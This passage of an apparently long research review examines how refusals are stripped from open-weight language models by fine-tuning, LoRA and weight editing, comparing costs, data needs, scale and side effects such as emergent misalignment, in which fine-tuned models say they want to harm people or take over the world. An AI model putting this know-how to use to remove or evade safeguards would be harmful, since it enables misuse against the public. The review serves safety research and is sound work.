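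The repair experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that the damage can extend beyond the opening of an answer. They took models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples and started each answer with a refusal phrase. For the version with the most safety training, unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, as the shallow account predicts. For the version trained on 256 extra refusals, they fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%, even though the answers opened by declining. Lyu and colleagues found that an unaltered model's answer can also turn harmful after a long stretch of refusal, and argue that depth alone is the wrong target.

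A developer's training method also affects how shallow a model's safety is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the preference pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. The difference persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens, where suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learned to assess each request in writing before deciding whether to answer. The effect of its safety training was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. Figures from Llama 2 may therefore not apply to models that reason before they answer.

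A model can still recognise harm even if its safety behaviour is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer went on, when the activations were read at special formatting tokens. This agrees with the evidence from weight editing that a model can keep detecting harm without refusing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the findings fit the shallow account in selected models and settings, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

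### TamperBench: searching for the worst case

Studies that train a model once, with one group of settings, can understate what a determined person could achieve. For *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for the version of each model that was most harmful while still being useful. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary base or chat models, and five were versions of one Llama model with published defences against tampering.

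The nine kinds of tampering were:

- fine-tuning on ordinary data, once with all the weights and once with LoRA;
- fine-tuning on harmful examples, again with all the weights and with LoRA;
- four specialised forms of harmful fine-tuning;
- one method that leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal representation of the input while it runs.

The researchers ran an automated search of 40 trials with different training settings for each combination of model and kind of fine-tuning, 6,720 in all. They did not run a search for the method that leaves the weights unchanged, because each run took seven to eight times as much computing. After each trial, they measured the model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. They reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the versions within their 10% limit on lost accuracy.

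| Kind of tampering | Mean StrongREJECT score, all 21 models |
|---|---|
| Most effective specialised fine-tuning | 0.84 |
| Harmful examples, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Other specialised fine-tuning (three kinds) | 0.76 to 0.79 |

Every model had at least one version that scored above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost accuracy. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were about equally easy to alter, with average scores across the malicious methods between 0.82 and 0.85 and worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The best specialised method produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but its average was only 0.02 above that of plain fine-tuning.

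With harmful examples, LoRA removed refusals almost as well as training all the weights, although it had preserved them after 100 examples of ordinary data. This is probably because harmful examples train the model directly to comply, and a small set of added parameters is enough to learn that. Ordinary examples weaken refusal only as a side effect, which is smaller with LoRA.

Ordinary data also raised scores, but much less than harmful data did, and with little loss of ability. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious methods.

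The separate parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain differences between models. Small models scored lower after tampering, though not necessarily because they were safer. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one, because its answers were less specific and convincing. The two refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%. Developers' later training had opposite effects in the two main families. Tampered Qwen3 chat models tended to score lower than tampered base models, partly because they still refused more often. Tampered Llama chat models scored higher than their base models, most clearly at 1 billion parameters, where the chat model refused less and gave more specific answers.

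A preliminary test also covered two larger models, using LoRA, 64 harmful examples and 30 trials each. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones, though two models are too few to show that larger ones are easier to alter.

The limit on lost accuracy matters most for full fine-tuning. Without it, harmful full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness scores, particularly for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

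These scores are not accurate to two decimal places. For a model that answers 45% of the questions correctly, the limit allows a drop of 4.5 percentage points, while the sampling error on 560 questions is about 2 points. Choosing the best of 40 imprecise results also tends to overstate the winner's score. The choice of grader makes a larger difference. The main results use a language model that follows the StrongREJECT rubric. With the small trained classifier instead, the malicious average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76, although the base and chat models of both families stayed in the same order.

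### The Safety Gap study: compliance and knowledge

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap, which is the increase in compliance multiplied by multiple-choice accuracy, in models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and fine-tuning hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, but compliance reached up to 95% after safeguard removal.

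Multiplying knowledge by compliance shows why the gap between the original and fine-tuned models widens with size. Suppose that the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of requests before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. The small model's product rises from 0.03 (0.55 × 0.05) to 0.50 (0.55 × 0.90), a gap of 0.47. The large model's rises from 0.04 to 0.77, a gap of 0.72, even though its compliance changed by the same amount. The large model's extra knowledge barely affects the product while it refuses nearly everything, but counts almost in full once it complies. Tests on the original models alone would therefore suggest that a larger release is hardly more dangerous than a smaller one.

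Even before alteration, the large model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied with many more dangerous requests than the other models, which leaves less room for a gap between its original and altered scores. A smaller gap for this model would reflect weaker original safeguards, so the gap is best read alongside the altered model's own score.

The product probably understates how much knowledge grows with model size. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so an accuracy of 55% means knowing about 40% of the answers, and 85% means knowing about 80%. Measured this way, knowledge doubles between the smallest and largest models, while raw accuracy rises by about half.

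The product also doesn't reflect damage to the model's writing. A judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, although multiple-choice accuracy had barely changed. The loss was smaller in larger models, so the difference between small and large models may be greater than the product suggests. Weight editing, which the study tested on all but the largest Llama model, left the quality of these answers almost unchanged.

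Dombrowski and colleagues found the widening gap in both families they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. They also deliberately used a small training set of 51 examples. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of the work, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that broader data might give different results, so their tests may not reveal everything an altered model could do.

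## Data, computing cost and skill compared

Published prices for removing a model's refusals range from under a dollar to several hundred dollars. Much of this variation arises because the prices include different expenses, so comparing them requires breaking each one down.

### What each route needs

For weight editing, Arditi and colleagues used a few hundred harmful and harmless requests, without answers. They calculated candidate directions from most of the requests and used the rest to choose among the candidates. Public collections contain plenty of both, so someone who wants to remove refusals in general can get this data for almost nothing.

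An edit limited to one subject takes more work. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) wanted models to help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. They used only about a hundred requests, but had to keep revising them because their first, more general sets removed refusals on every subject.

Preference optimisation needs either ranked answers or a judge. Human rankings are slow to collect, and the public preference datasets listed in *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) range from tens of thousands of rated items to more than 100,000. Microsoft's researchers used a judge instead of human rankings, which let them train on a single request.

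Supervised fine-tuning needs written answers, and studies have used anywhere from ten to thousands of them.

More data does not reliably remove more refusals. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares fine-tuning and weight editing on the same six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, about a hundred of them harmful, while the edits used no example answers. Each method removed more refusals than the other on three of the six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing cut the refusal rate from 98.4% to 9.9%, and fine-tuning cut it to 24.9%. In a small Qwen model that reasons before answering, editing cut the rate only from 81.2% to 70.6%, while fine-tuning cut it to 34.8%.

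### Why "one example" and "no data" are not comparable

"One example" counts only the requests used in training and leaves out the judge's scores. In a hypothetical run of 100 cycles with ten answers per cycle, the judge would supply 1,000 scores. The judge can score answers because it was itself trained on far more than one example.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports the computing needed when researchers train the judge as well as the model. Training the judge took 12 to 20 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and a full training cycle took 232 to 240. The study made models safer, so its figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude for removing safety behaviour. Someone who used an existing judge and trained on one request would probably need much less.

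A weight edit described as needing "no data" still requires contrasting requests and a way to choose among possible edits. Halloran scored the candidates with a classifier that another group had trained. In Young's 2025 comparison, a single-pass edit took about two minutes, whereas an automated search through 50 versions took 33 to 109 minutes on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, or roughly one to two minutes per version. The search uses computing time to make choices that a skilled person would otherwise have to make.

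### What a price includes

The full cost of an altered model is roughly

total = *D* + *n* × (*T* + *E*) + *S*,

where *D* is the cost of preparing data, *n* is the number of attempts, *T* is the cost of one training or editing run, *E* is the cost of checking its result, and *S* is the cost of running the finished model. A quoted price often covers *T* alone. Suppose one run costs $2.50, checking it costs $10, the data costs $150 and the twentieth attempt succeeds. The total before anyone uses the model is $150 + 20 × $12.50 = $400, or 160 times the price of the successful run.

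Even in harmless projects, the main training runs can account for less than half of the computing time. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of LoRA and full fine-tuning for safety classifiers, reports a full bill of $88.60 for 109 GPU-hours, of which the main training runs used 45. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), a study of AI agents, reports $84 for supervised fine-tuning and $184 for a form of reinforcement learning, but these figures exclude final evaluation and discarded development runs.

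The price of the same work can depend on how much of a rented machine is used. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) estimates that 368.6 GPU-hours of LoRA training would cost about $1,012 if all eight GPUs in the machine are in use, and about $8,093 if only one is.

Evaluating a model can take longer than altering it. Young estimates that full benchmarking of one 7-billion-parameter model takes 4 to 6 GPU-hours, which is 120 to 180 times as long as a two-minute edit. The difference in price is smaller, because Young ran the benchmarks on cheaper processors.

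The best-known historical cost figure is less than $200, from Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. This covered generating example answers with a language model and renting one GPU. A person also read all 886 of the altered model's answers to one set of test questions, which would take about 15 hours at a minute each.

| Work | Alteration | Published figure | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
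|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Fine-tuning, up to 70 billion parameters | Under $200 | Synthetic data and GPU rental | Reading the answers |
| Arditi and colleagues | Editing, 70 billion | Under $5 | Computing, not itemised | People's time |
| Volkov | Fine-tuning, 70 billion | Under $2.50 | GPU time for one run | Thousands of existing example answers |
| Young | Editing, 7 to 12 billion | 33 to 109 minutes | A 50-version search | Full benchmarking |

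In the table, the price of fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model appears to fall about eightyfold between 2023 and 2024. The later price is lower partly because the software was faster and partly because Volkov reused data from earlier projects, including the set for which Lermen and colleagues had already paid *D*.

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports a cost of about $500 for Kimi K2.5, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, $500 buys roughly 170 to 250 GPU-hours, or about a day on a machine with eight GPUs. GPUs with enough memory for such a model often cost more, so $500 would buy less time. Thorough testing could easily cost more than the alteration. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) reports that one run of a general benchmark index on the later and larger Kimi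 K3 cost $2,437.

### Skill

For small models, public software now automates much of weight editing. One of the four programs that Young tested ran on all 16 models, but another ran on only five because it depended on a software library that didn't support the rest. Someone editing an unusual model may therefore still need to understand its design.

Larger models require more engineering. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for a security company, had to combine several pieces of software because the program they used to run models gave no access to the activations they needed. Judge-scored training also takes skill, since someone has to set the judge's standards and notice when the model learns to meet them with poor answers.

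Supervised fine-tuning uses the most familiar software of the three methods, and businesses routinely use it for ordinary purposes. Judging the quality of the altered model's answers is harder than running the fine-tuning.

### Does size protect a model?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It divides much of its computation among subnetworks called experts and uses only some of them for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the parameters active for each token at 104 billion, or about 4% of the total. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts.

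The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. That is more than 30 times the memory of a 48-gigabyte laptop, and more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory in the eight-processor machine that Hadetskyi and colleagues used for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The calculation for an edit can handle one table of weights at a time, but finding a direction and testing the result both require running the model.

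The machine in the study of agent security rents for about $22 an hour and has 320 gigabytes of processor memory. Six of them would hold Kimi K3 with some working memory left over, for about $130 an hour, or roughly $3,200 a day and $95,000 a month. Few individuals could afford to keep the model running, but some could afford a day, and a hosting company could spread the monthly cost over many customers. Newer processors would change these numbers, but probably not this conclusion.

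Companies other than Moonshot, the developer, already host Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), dated two weeks after the weights came out, tested the official weights on a third party's service, without the filter that was active on Moonshot's own. Those weights still had their refusals, but removing refusals doesn't make a model larger, so an altered copy would run on the same machines and its users would need only an account.

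UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were public and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits. Users who wanted the model for that purpose would therefore not need to remove its refusals.

As small models improve, size also becomes less of a barrier to running or modifying a model of a given ability. Volkov notes that Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored about the same on MMLU as the earlier 65-billion-parameter version of the original Llama. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with roughly half a trillion parameters, outscored three models with about a trillion. Larger open models still tended to score higher on that test, so the most capable ones may remain hard to run at home.

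A better argument that size makes safety behaviour harder to remove is that edits to very large models have uncertain results. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that refusal was spread more widely through the layers of such models than in the smaller models of 2024. Their edit cut Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7% on their own test set, but only from 88% to 51% on requests from established benchmarks. The edited model complied less often when requests differed more from those used to calculate the edit.

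Size did not predict how well an edit worked, though. Applied to 24 models, the same procedure lowered refusals by 38.9 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but by 1.4 points in a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. It lowered them by 22.8 points in Kimi K2 and had no effect on refusals in a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model. Hadetskyi and colleagues add that other editing methods can work on the resistant models, but these remove refusals on every subject.

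An edit can also damage a large model. The biggest loss in the study was 2.8 percentage points on a shortened MMLU, in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and every other model stayed within 0.6 points of its original score. These scores and the refusal rates are both rough, because MMLU doesn't measure some kinds of damage and the refusal rates came from keyword matching. The work on all 24 models took only about 600 GPU-hours, an average of 25 each, with six strengths of edit per model. An organisation that could run a trillion-parameter model would have enough computing power for several failed attempts.

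### What a defender gains by raising the cost

How hard it is to remove safety behaviour from a defended model depends on the easiest method that still works. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that defences designed against harmful fine-tuning could leave models exposed to methods that involve no training. A developer's report that fine-tuning now takes 100 times as much compute is therefore not enough to show that refusals have become harder to remove.

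The effect of a price increase also depends on the starting price. A hundredfold increase turns $2.50 into $250, which a hobbyist could pay, and $500 into $50,000, which would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group.

Making attempts fail may raise the total cost more than making each run slower. In the $400 example, doubling the cost of a run adds $50, whereas doubling the number of attempts adds $250, because every failure also needs checking. Making attempts fail works only if the failures are hard to predict. Once someone publishes a reliable method, everyone else needs fewer attempts (*n*).

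Sharing the result reduces the cost per user further. Volkov's fine-tuning produced a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone could add to their own copy of the model. If 1,000 people use the result of a $50,000 effort, it costs $50 per user, and they need neither the data nor the skill that went into it. Defenders can still gain time, since each new model needs its own alteration. Volkov counted 20 days between the release of Llama 3 70B and the first high-quality public version without refusals.

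## How deep the change in behaviour goes

Two altered models can comply with the same share of harmful requests and still behave very differently. Fidelity is how completely an alteration removes refusals, how sound the resulting answers are, and how little else in the model's behaviour changes. Measuring it means asking four questions:

- Have refusals gone on every topic, or only on some?
- Are the answers sound?
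- Does the model still recognise harmful requests as harmful?
- Has its behaviour changed in situations that have nothing to do with refusal?

### Refusals that survive

The same kind of edit removes more refusal from some models than from others. Reblitz-Richardson removed one direction from each of three models, choosing the layer separately for each. On harmful requests set aside for testing, the refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B.

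The measured change also depends on the topic of the requests. Young edited an older and a newer release from each of five pairs of models and tested them on 972 harmful requests. After direction-based edits, each newer release's refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older one's. In the Gemma pair, the newer release's extra refusals came from a collection of requests for malicious code, and it refused less often than the older release on the public test sets. Testing on the public sets alone would therefore have suggested that the older Gemma model was harder to alter.

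Microsoft's training on a single request seems to have removed refusals more evenly, since GPT-OSS-20B then complied with most requests in every category tested. But Young tested different models and requests, so the two results don't show which method removes refusals on more topics.

A model can also stop using the usual refusal wording and still refuse. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) switched off 50 neurons (single units in a model's calculations) in a small Qwen model and classified its answers to 520 harmful requests. Most often, the model replaced "I'm unable to assist" with a flat statement that the activity was illegal and unethical, and still gave no help. A keyword list limited to first-person apologies would count these answers as compliance.

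Refusals can become less likely without disappearing. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested models five times after each round of training on ordinary instructions. One model refused a request and rebuked the user on one run, but answered the same request with racist remarks on another. Testing each request only once would have shown just one of these behaviours.

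### Losing refusals and learning a task

Isaac and Gervais come closest to comparing different methods on the same models. They altered three Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters) and tested 11 versions of each on 60 prompts: 30 authorised security tasks, 20 ordinary tasks and 10 harmful requests outside the authorised work. This produced 1,980 answers.

Some versions used projection, which subtracts a direction from the activations at one layer while the model runs. Others used LoRA training on security tasks, ordinary tasks or both. The table gives averages over the three models for nine of the versions.

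| Version | Security score | Security tasks refused | Ordinary score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Prompt stating that the work is authorised | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal-related directions removed | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
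| LoRA, ordinary data only | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| LoRA, security tasks only | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| LoRA aimed at refusals | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| LoRA aimed at refusals, plus ordinary data | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Removing the refusal direction did almost the reverse of what a security team would want. Refusals of security tasks fell from 0.17 to 0.11, but removing a random direction had the same effect, and so did a prompt stating that the work was authorised. On harmful requests, removing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while removing a random direction left it unchanged.

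Even the small rise in the security score, from 0.46 to 0.50, may not be real. The same kind of projection raised the largest model's score from 0.39 to 0.54 in the full test but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.53 in a pilot with 26 prompts.

LoRA training on security tasks raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.87, and most of that gain cannot have come from losing refusals. The original models refused 17% of the tasks. If a refused task scores zero, they averaged about 0.55 on the rest, so ending every refusal without improving the answers would have raised the overall score only to about 0.55. The remaining 0.32 came from doing the tasks better, or at least from giving answers in the form that the scoring rules rewarded. The models could have learned that form from the training examples, which covered the same kinds of task as the test.

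Isaac and Gervais also ran automated tests on repairs to four pieces of code. The original model passed one, while two of the LoRA versions and the version with four directions removed each passed two. Four pieces of code are too few to settle whether the modified models had become more skilled.

Losing refusals and learning a task are different effects. Projection along the refusal direction made the models more willing to help with misuse but hardly better at security work. Training on the security tasks made them much better at that work and removed every refusal of it, but had little effect on how they responded to the harmful requests.

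Developers add ordinary data to preserve general ability, but both LoRA versions that included it had higher unsafe compliance (0.30 and 0.27) than the two without it (0.13 each). This result is less expected, though it would fit the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident.

However, all the figures for unsafe compliance come from the same ten prompts, which were put to three models, giving 30 answers per version. The original models gave 3 unsafe answers, the versions without the refusal direction 14, those trained only on security tasks 4, and those trained on refusals and ordinary data 8. The difference between 4 and 8 could easily be chance, but the difference between 3 and 14 is harder to explain that way. It also persisted when Isaac and Gervais repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, where projection gave an unsafe compliance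 rate of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for LoRA on security tasks. But those runs reused the ten prompts, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of harmful request.

Model size may also matter. The 3-billion-parameter model complied with none of the ten requests after any of the LoRA training, so all the increases came from the two smaller models.

The scores are also weak evidence that the unsafe answers would work. A program counted an answer as unsafe if it didn't refuse and contained procedural language. A fluent procedure can be wrong, and some defences train models to give deliberately false answers.

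The study did not test permanent weight edits or preference optimisation. A permanent edit can stop every layer from writing along a direction, but after projection at one layer, later layers can add the direction back. The projection results may therefore understate how much refusal a weight edit would remove.

### Two models with the same compliance rate

Suppose two altered copies of the same model each answer 90% of harmful requests. A compliance test would not distinguish them, even if one gives those requests an average rating of 8 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful) and the other gives them an average of 2.

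The difference would affect how people could use and repair the models. A host could use model A to screen requests before answering them, but model B would let most harmful ones through. Repairing A might only require getting it to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful, which could explain why Guo and colleagues could repair a fine-tuned Llama model with only ten safety examples. Repairing B might also require restoring its ability to recognise harm.

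However, B might have learned to give low ratings while its activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This is possible because models can encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A thorough test would therefore examine both the ratings and the activations.

Some real models resemble A. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that developers had trained to reason through problems in mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to 60% to 95%, although the threshold for harm was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked whether the same requests were safe, the trained models still called 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

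All 313 requests are harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. Many of their harmful answers followed reasoning that excused the request, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal.

A model may recognise harm when asked about it directly, but less strongly while answering a request. Yong and Bach tracked a direction for perceived harm in one model's activations and found that the signal weakened as the model wrote justifications for complying. Strengthening the signal again could bring refusals back.

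Russinovich and colleagues put the rating question to a real model for their Microsoft study. They used 100 harmful or sensitive requests and compared the original Gemma 3 12B with a version trained to comply on a single request. They calculated an expected rating from the probability that the model gave to each digit:

expected rating = Σ *i* × *p*(*i*), for *i* from 0 to 9.

A model that gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 8 and 0.4 to the digit 3 has an expected rating of 6.0. The measure therefore reflects the probability given to other digits, even when the most likely digit stays the same.

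The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. The altered model rated 93% of the requests lower than the original model did, and 3% higher. The training had evidently changed more than the model's willingness to answer. But the new mean is still in the upper half of the scale, so the model had moved only part of the way from A towards B.

The test included no harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the model now rates harmful requests closer to harmless ones or rates everything about two points lower. In the second case, it would still distinguish harm about as well as before. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the training changed a general notion of harmfulness, but the result could also reflect a change in how the model uses the scale.

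They also examined the directions linked to refusal in a Gemma 2 model. Removing the original model's four main directions cut its refusals on 42 requests from 100% to 28.6%. Removing the four directions estimated from the trained version instead cut them only to 61.9%. The two sets overlapped, with an average angle of 29 degrees between them. Training had therefore preserved part of the original structure and altered the rest.

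None of this shows whether training lowers harm ratings more than editing does, because no edited model took the rating test.

### Unrelated behaviour after an edit

A weight edit can change decisions that involve no refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model. Each version received the same briefings and predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in a given week. Each version made 5,400 predictions, covering 18 weeks with five samples per decision. No version refused the task.

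Both edited models predicted a rise more often than their originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Both edited models also wrote longer criticisms of their own decisions, with fewer words expressing uncertainty.

A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain these changes. All four versions produced answers in the required format, and Qwen did equally well before and after the edit on other checks of instruction-following. However, the comparison did not include a model with a random direction removed, so it can't show whether removing refusal caused the optimism or whether any edit of similar size would have done so. The same person also edited both models, so the result may not hold for other edits.

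Fafuła had to discard an earlier set of results because a formatting file supplied with the edited Gemma had garbled its instructions. Differences between downloaded models can therefore come from the files supplied with them as well as from their weights.

Reblitz-Richardson's tests did include random directions, and these did not reduce accuracy on moral judgements as the edit to Llama 3.1 did. With the edit at half strength, Llama already got four fewer of 48 judgements right while still refusing 90% of the time, so the side effect appeared before the intended drop in refusals. Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 stayed close to their original scores.

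After the edit, a simple classifier could still identify moral content from the activations of all three models with 100% accuracy, even though Llama's judgements had become less accurate.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can have much broader side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, because the training data contained no such statements.

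Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals because the model may introduce harm that the user did not ask for. This makes it a danger to ordinary users with innocent questions, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals does harm only when it receives a harmful request.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. To separate the influence of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed neutral sentences. Two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned in both of two runs, and three more did in only one. The two that did so in both runs were among the largest models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters.

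They also found that misalignment tended to appear late in training. In the runs that produced it, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. The length of training, as well as the data, can therefore affect how much a model's behaviour changes.

The choice of questions also inflated the best-known figure. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on the 48 questions it had chosen in advance.

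Training on other kinds of data can produce higher rates of misaligned answers than training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models fine-tuned separately on narrow material about medicine, finance and sports. Between 27% and 35% of their answers to prompts outside those subjects were misaligned.

One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a character the model could already imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends a version of this view. It also cites evidence that misalignment remains after some fixes and reappears in particular contexts, so a model can pass a standard test and still be misaligned.

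The strongest doubts concern how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also made models misaligned through narrow training. A few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery depended on differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The experiment undermines claims about how easily models recover more than it undermines the finding that narrow training can change broad behaviour.

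Measurement is also a problem, especially when studying refusal removal. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment.

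The rates for dangerous content, abuse, hostility to humanity and help with weapons of mass destruction include refusals, as good outcomes. The rates for deception, sycophancy, discrimination and false statements exclude them. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and gives 15 bad answers to the other 60. The rate is 15% by the first method and 25% by the second. If the model stops refusing and its new answers are bad just as often, the first rate rises to 25% and the second doesn't change.

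A model that has lost only its refusals could therefore appear more misaligned on half of the eight behaviours, and a single overall score would not show why. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ greatly in which behaviours changed. But they trained each model only once per dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can come out differently.

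Most importantly, the datasets in the emergent misalignment studies were not designed to remove refusals. They contain harmful answers, such as insecure code or bad advice, to requests that may be innocent. Training to remove refusals usually pairs a harmful request with the help it asks for. A model could learn to work against its user from the first kind of data and to obey from the second. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that removing refusals has them.

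### Are edits shallow and training deep?

Training may change a model more deeply than weight editing does, because it can adjust every weight, while an edit can remove a single direction. After weight edits, moral content could still be read from the activations of three models. Training on one request lowered a model's harm ratings, and training on insecure code broadly changed the behaviour of some models.

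But a small change to the weights can have broad effects. Domingues and colleagues note that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which has the same form as a one-direction edit. The edited models also became more optimistic about shares, and Llama became less accurate on moral judgements.

Training can leave a good deal intact. The reasoning models still classed harmful requests as unsafe, and Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signal for harm survived fine-tuning on harmful requests. In Isaac and Gervais's test, training on security tasks led to fewer unsafe answers than projection along one direction. The choice of model and training data seems to matter at least as much as the choice between editing and training.

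The evidence can't rank the routes, because most of the relevant tests covered only one kind of alteration.

| Test | Altered models that took it |
|---|---|
| Rating harmful requests from 0 to 9 | One model after judge-scored training |
| Classing harmful requests as safe or unsafe | Several models after ordinary reasoning training |
| Moral judgements | Three models after a one-direction edit |
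| Predictions about shares | Two models after weight editing |
| Eight kinds of misaligned behaviour | Eight models after narrow supervised fine-tuning |

To compare the methods directly, researchers would use each one to alter copies of the same model until all the copies complied equally often with harmful requests. They would then run all of these tests on every copy and rate the answers to harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They would also need control copies, some with a random direction removed and others trained for as long on ordinary data, to separate the effects of losing refusals from those of editing or training in general.

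## What general ability is lost

Most models whose refusals have been removed score about as well as the originals on ordinary tests, but a few score much worse. Researchers suspect a different cause for each method. A weight edit may remove useful features that overlap with refusal, and training against a judge may reward answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. Fine-tuning may overwrite what the model learned earlier, and this explanation has the strongest evidence.

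### Arithmetic scores after weight editing

Young's 2025 comparison of editing methods gives three models' test scores before and after editing. One method searched 50 versions of the edit for a version with few refusals and a low KL divergence, while the other two methods were single-pass. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

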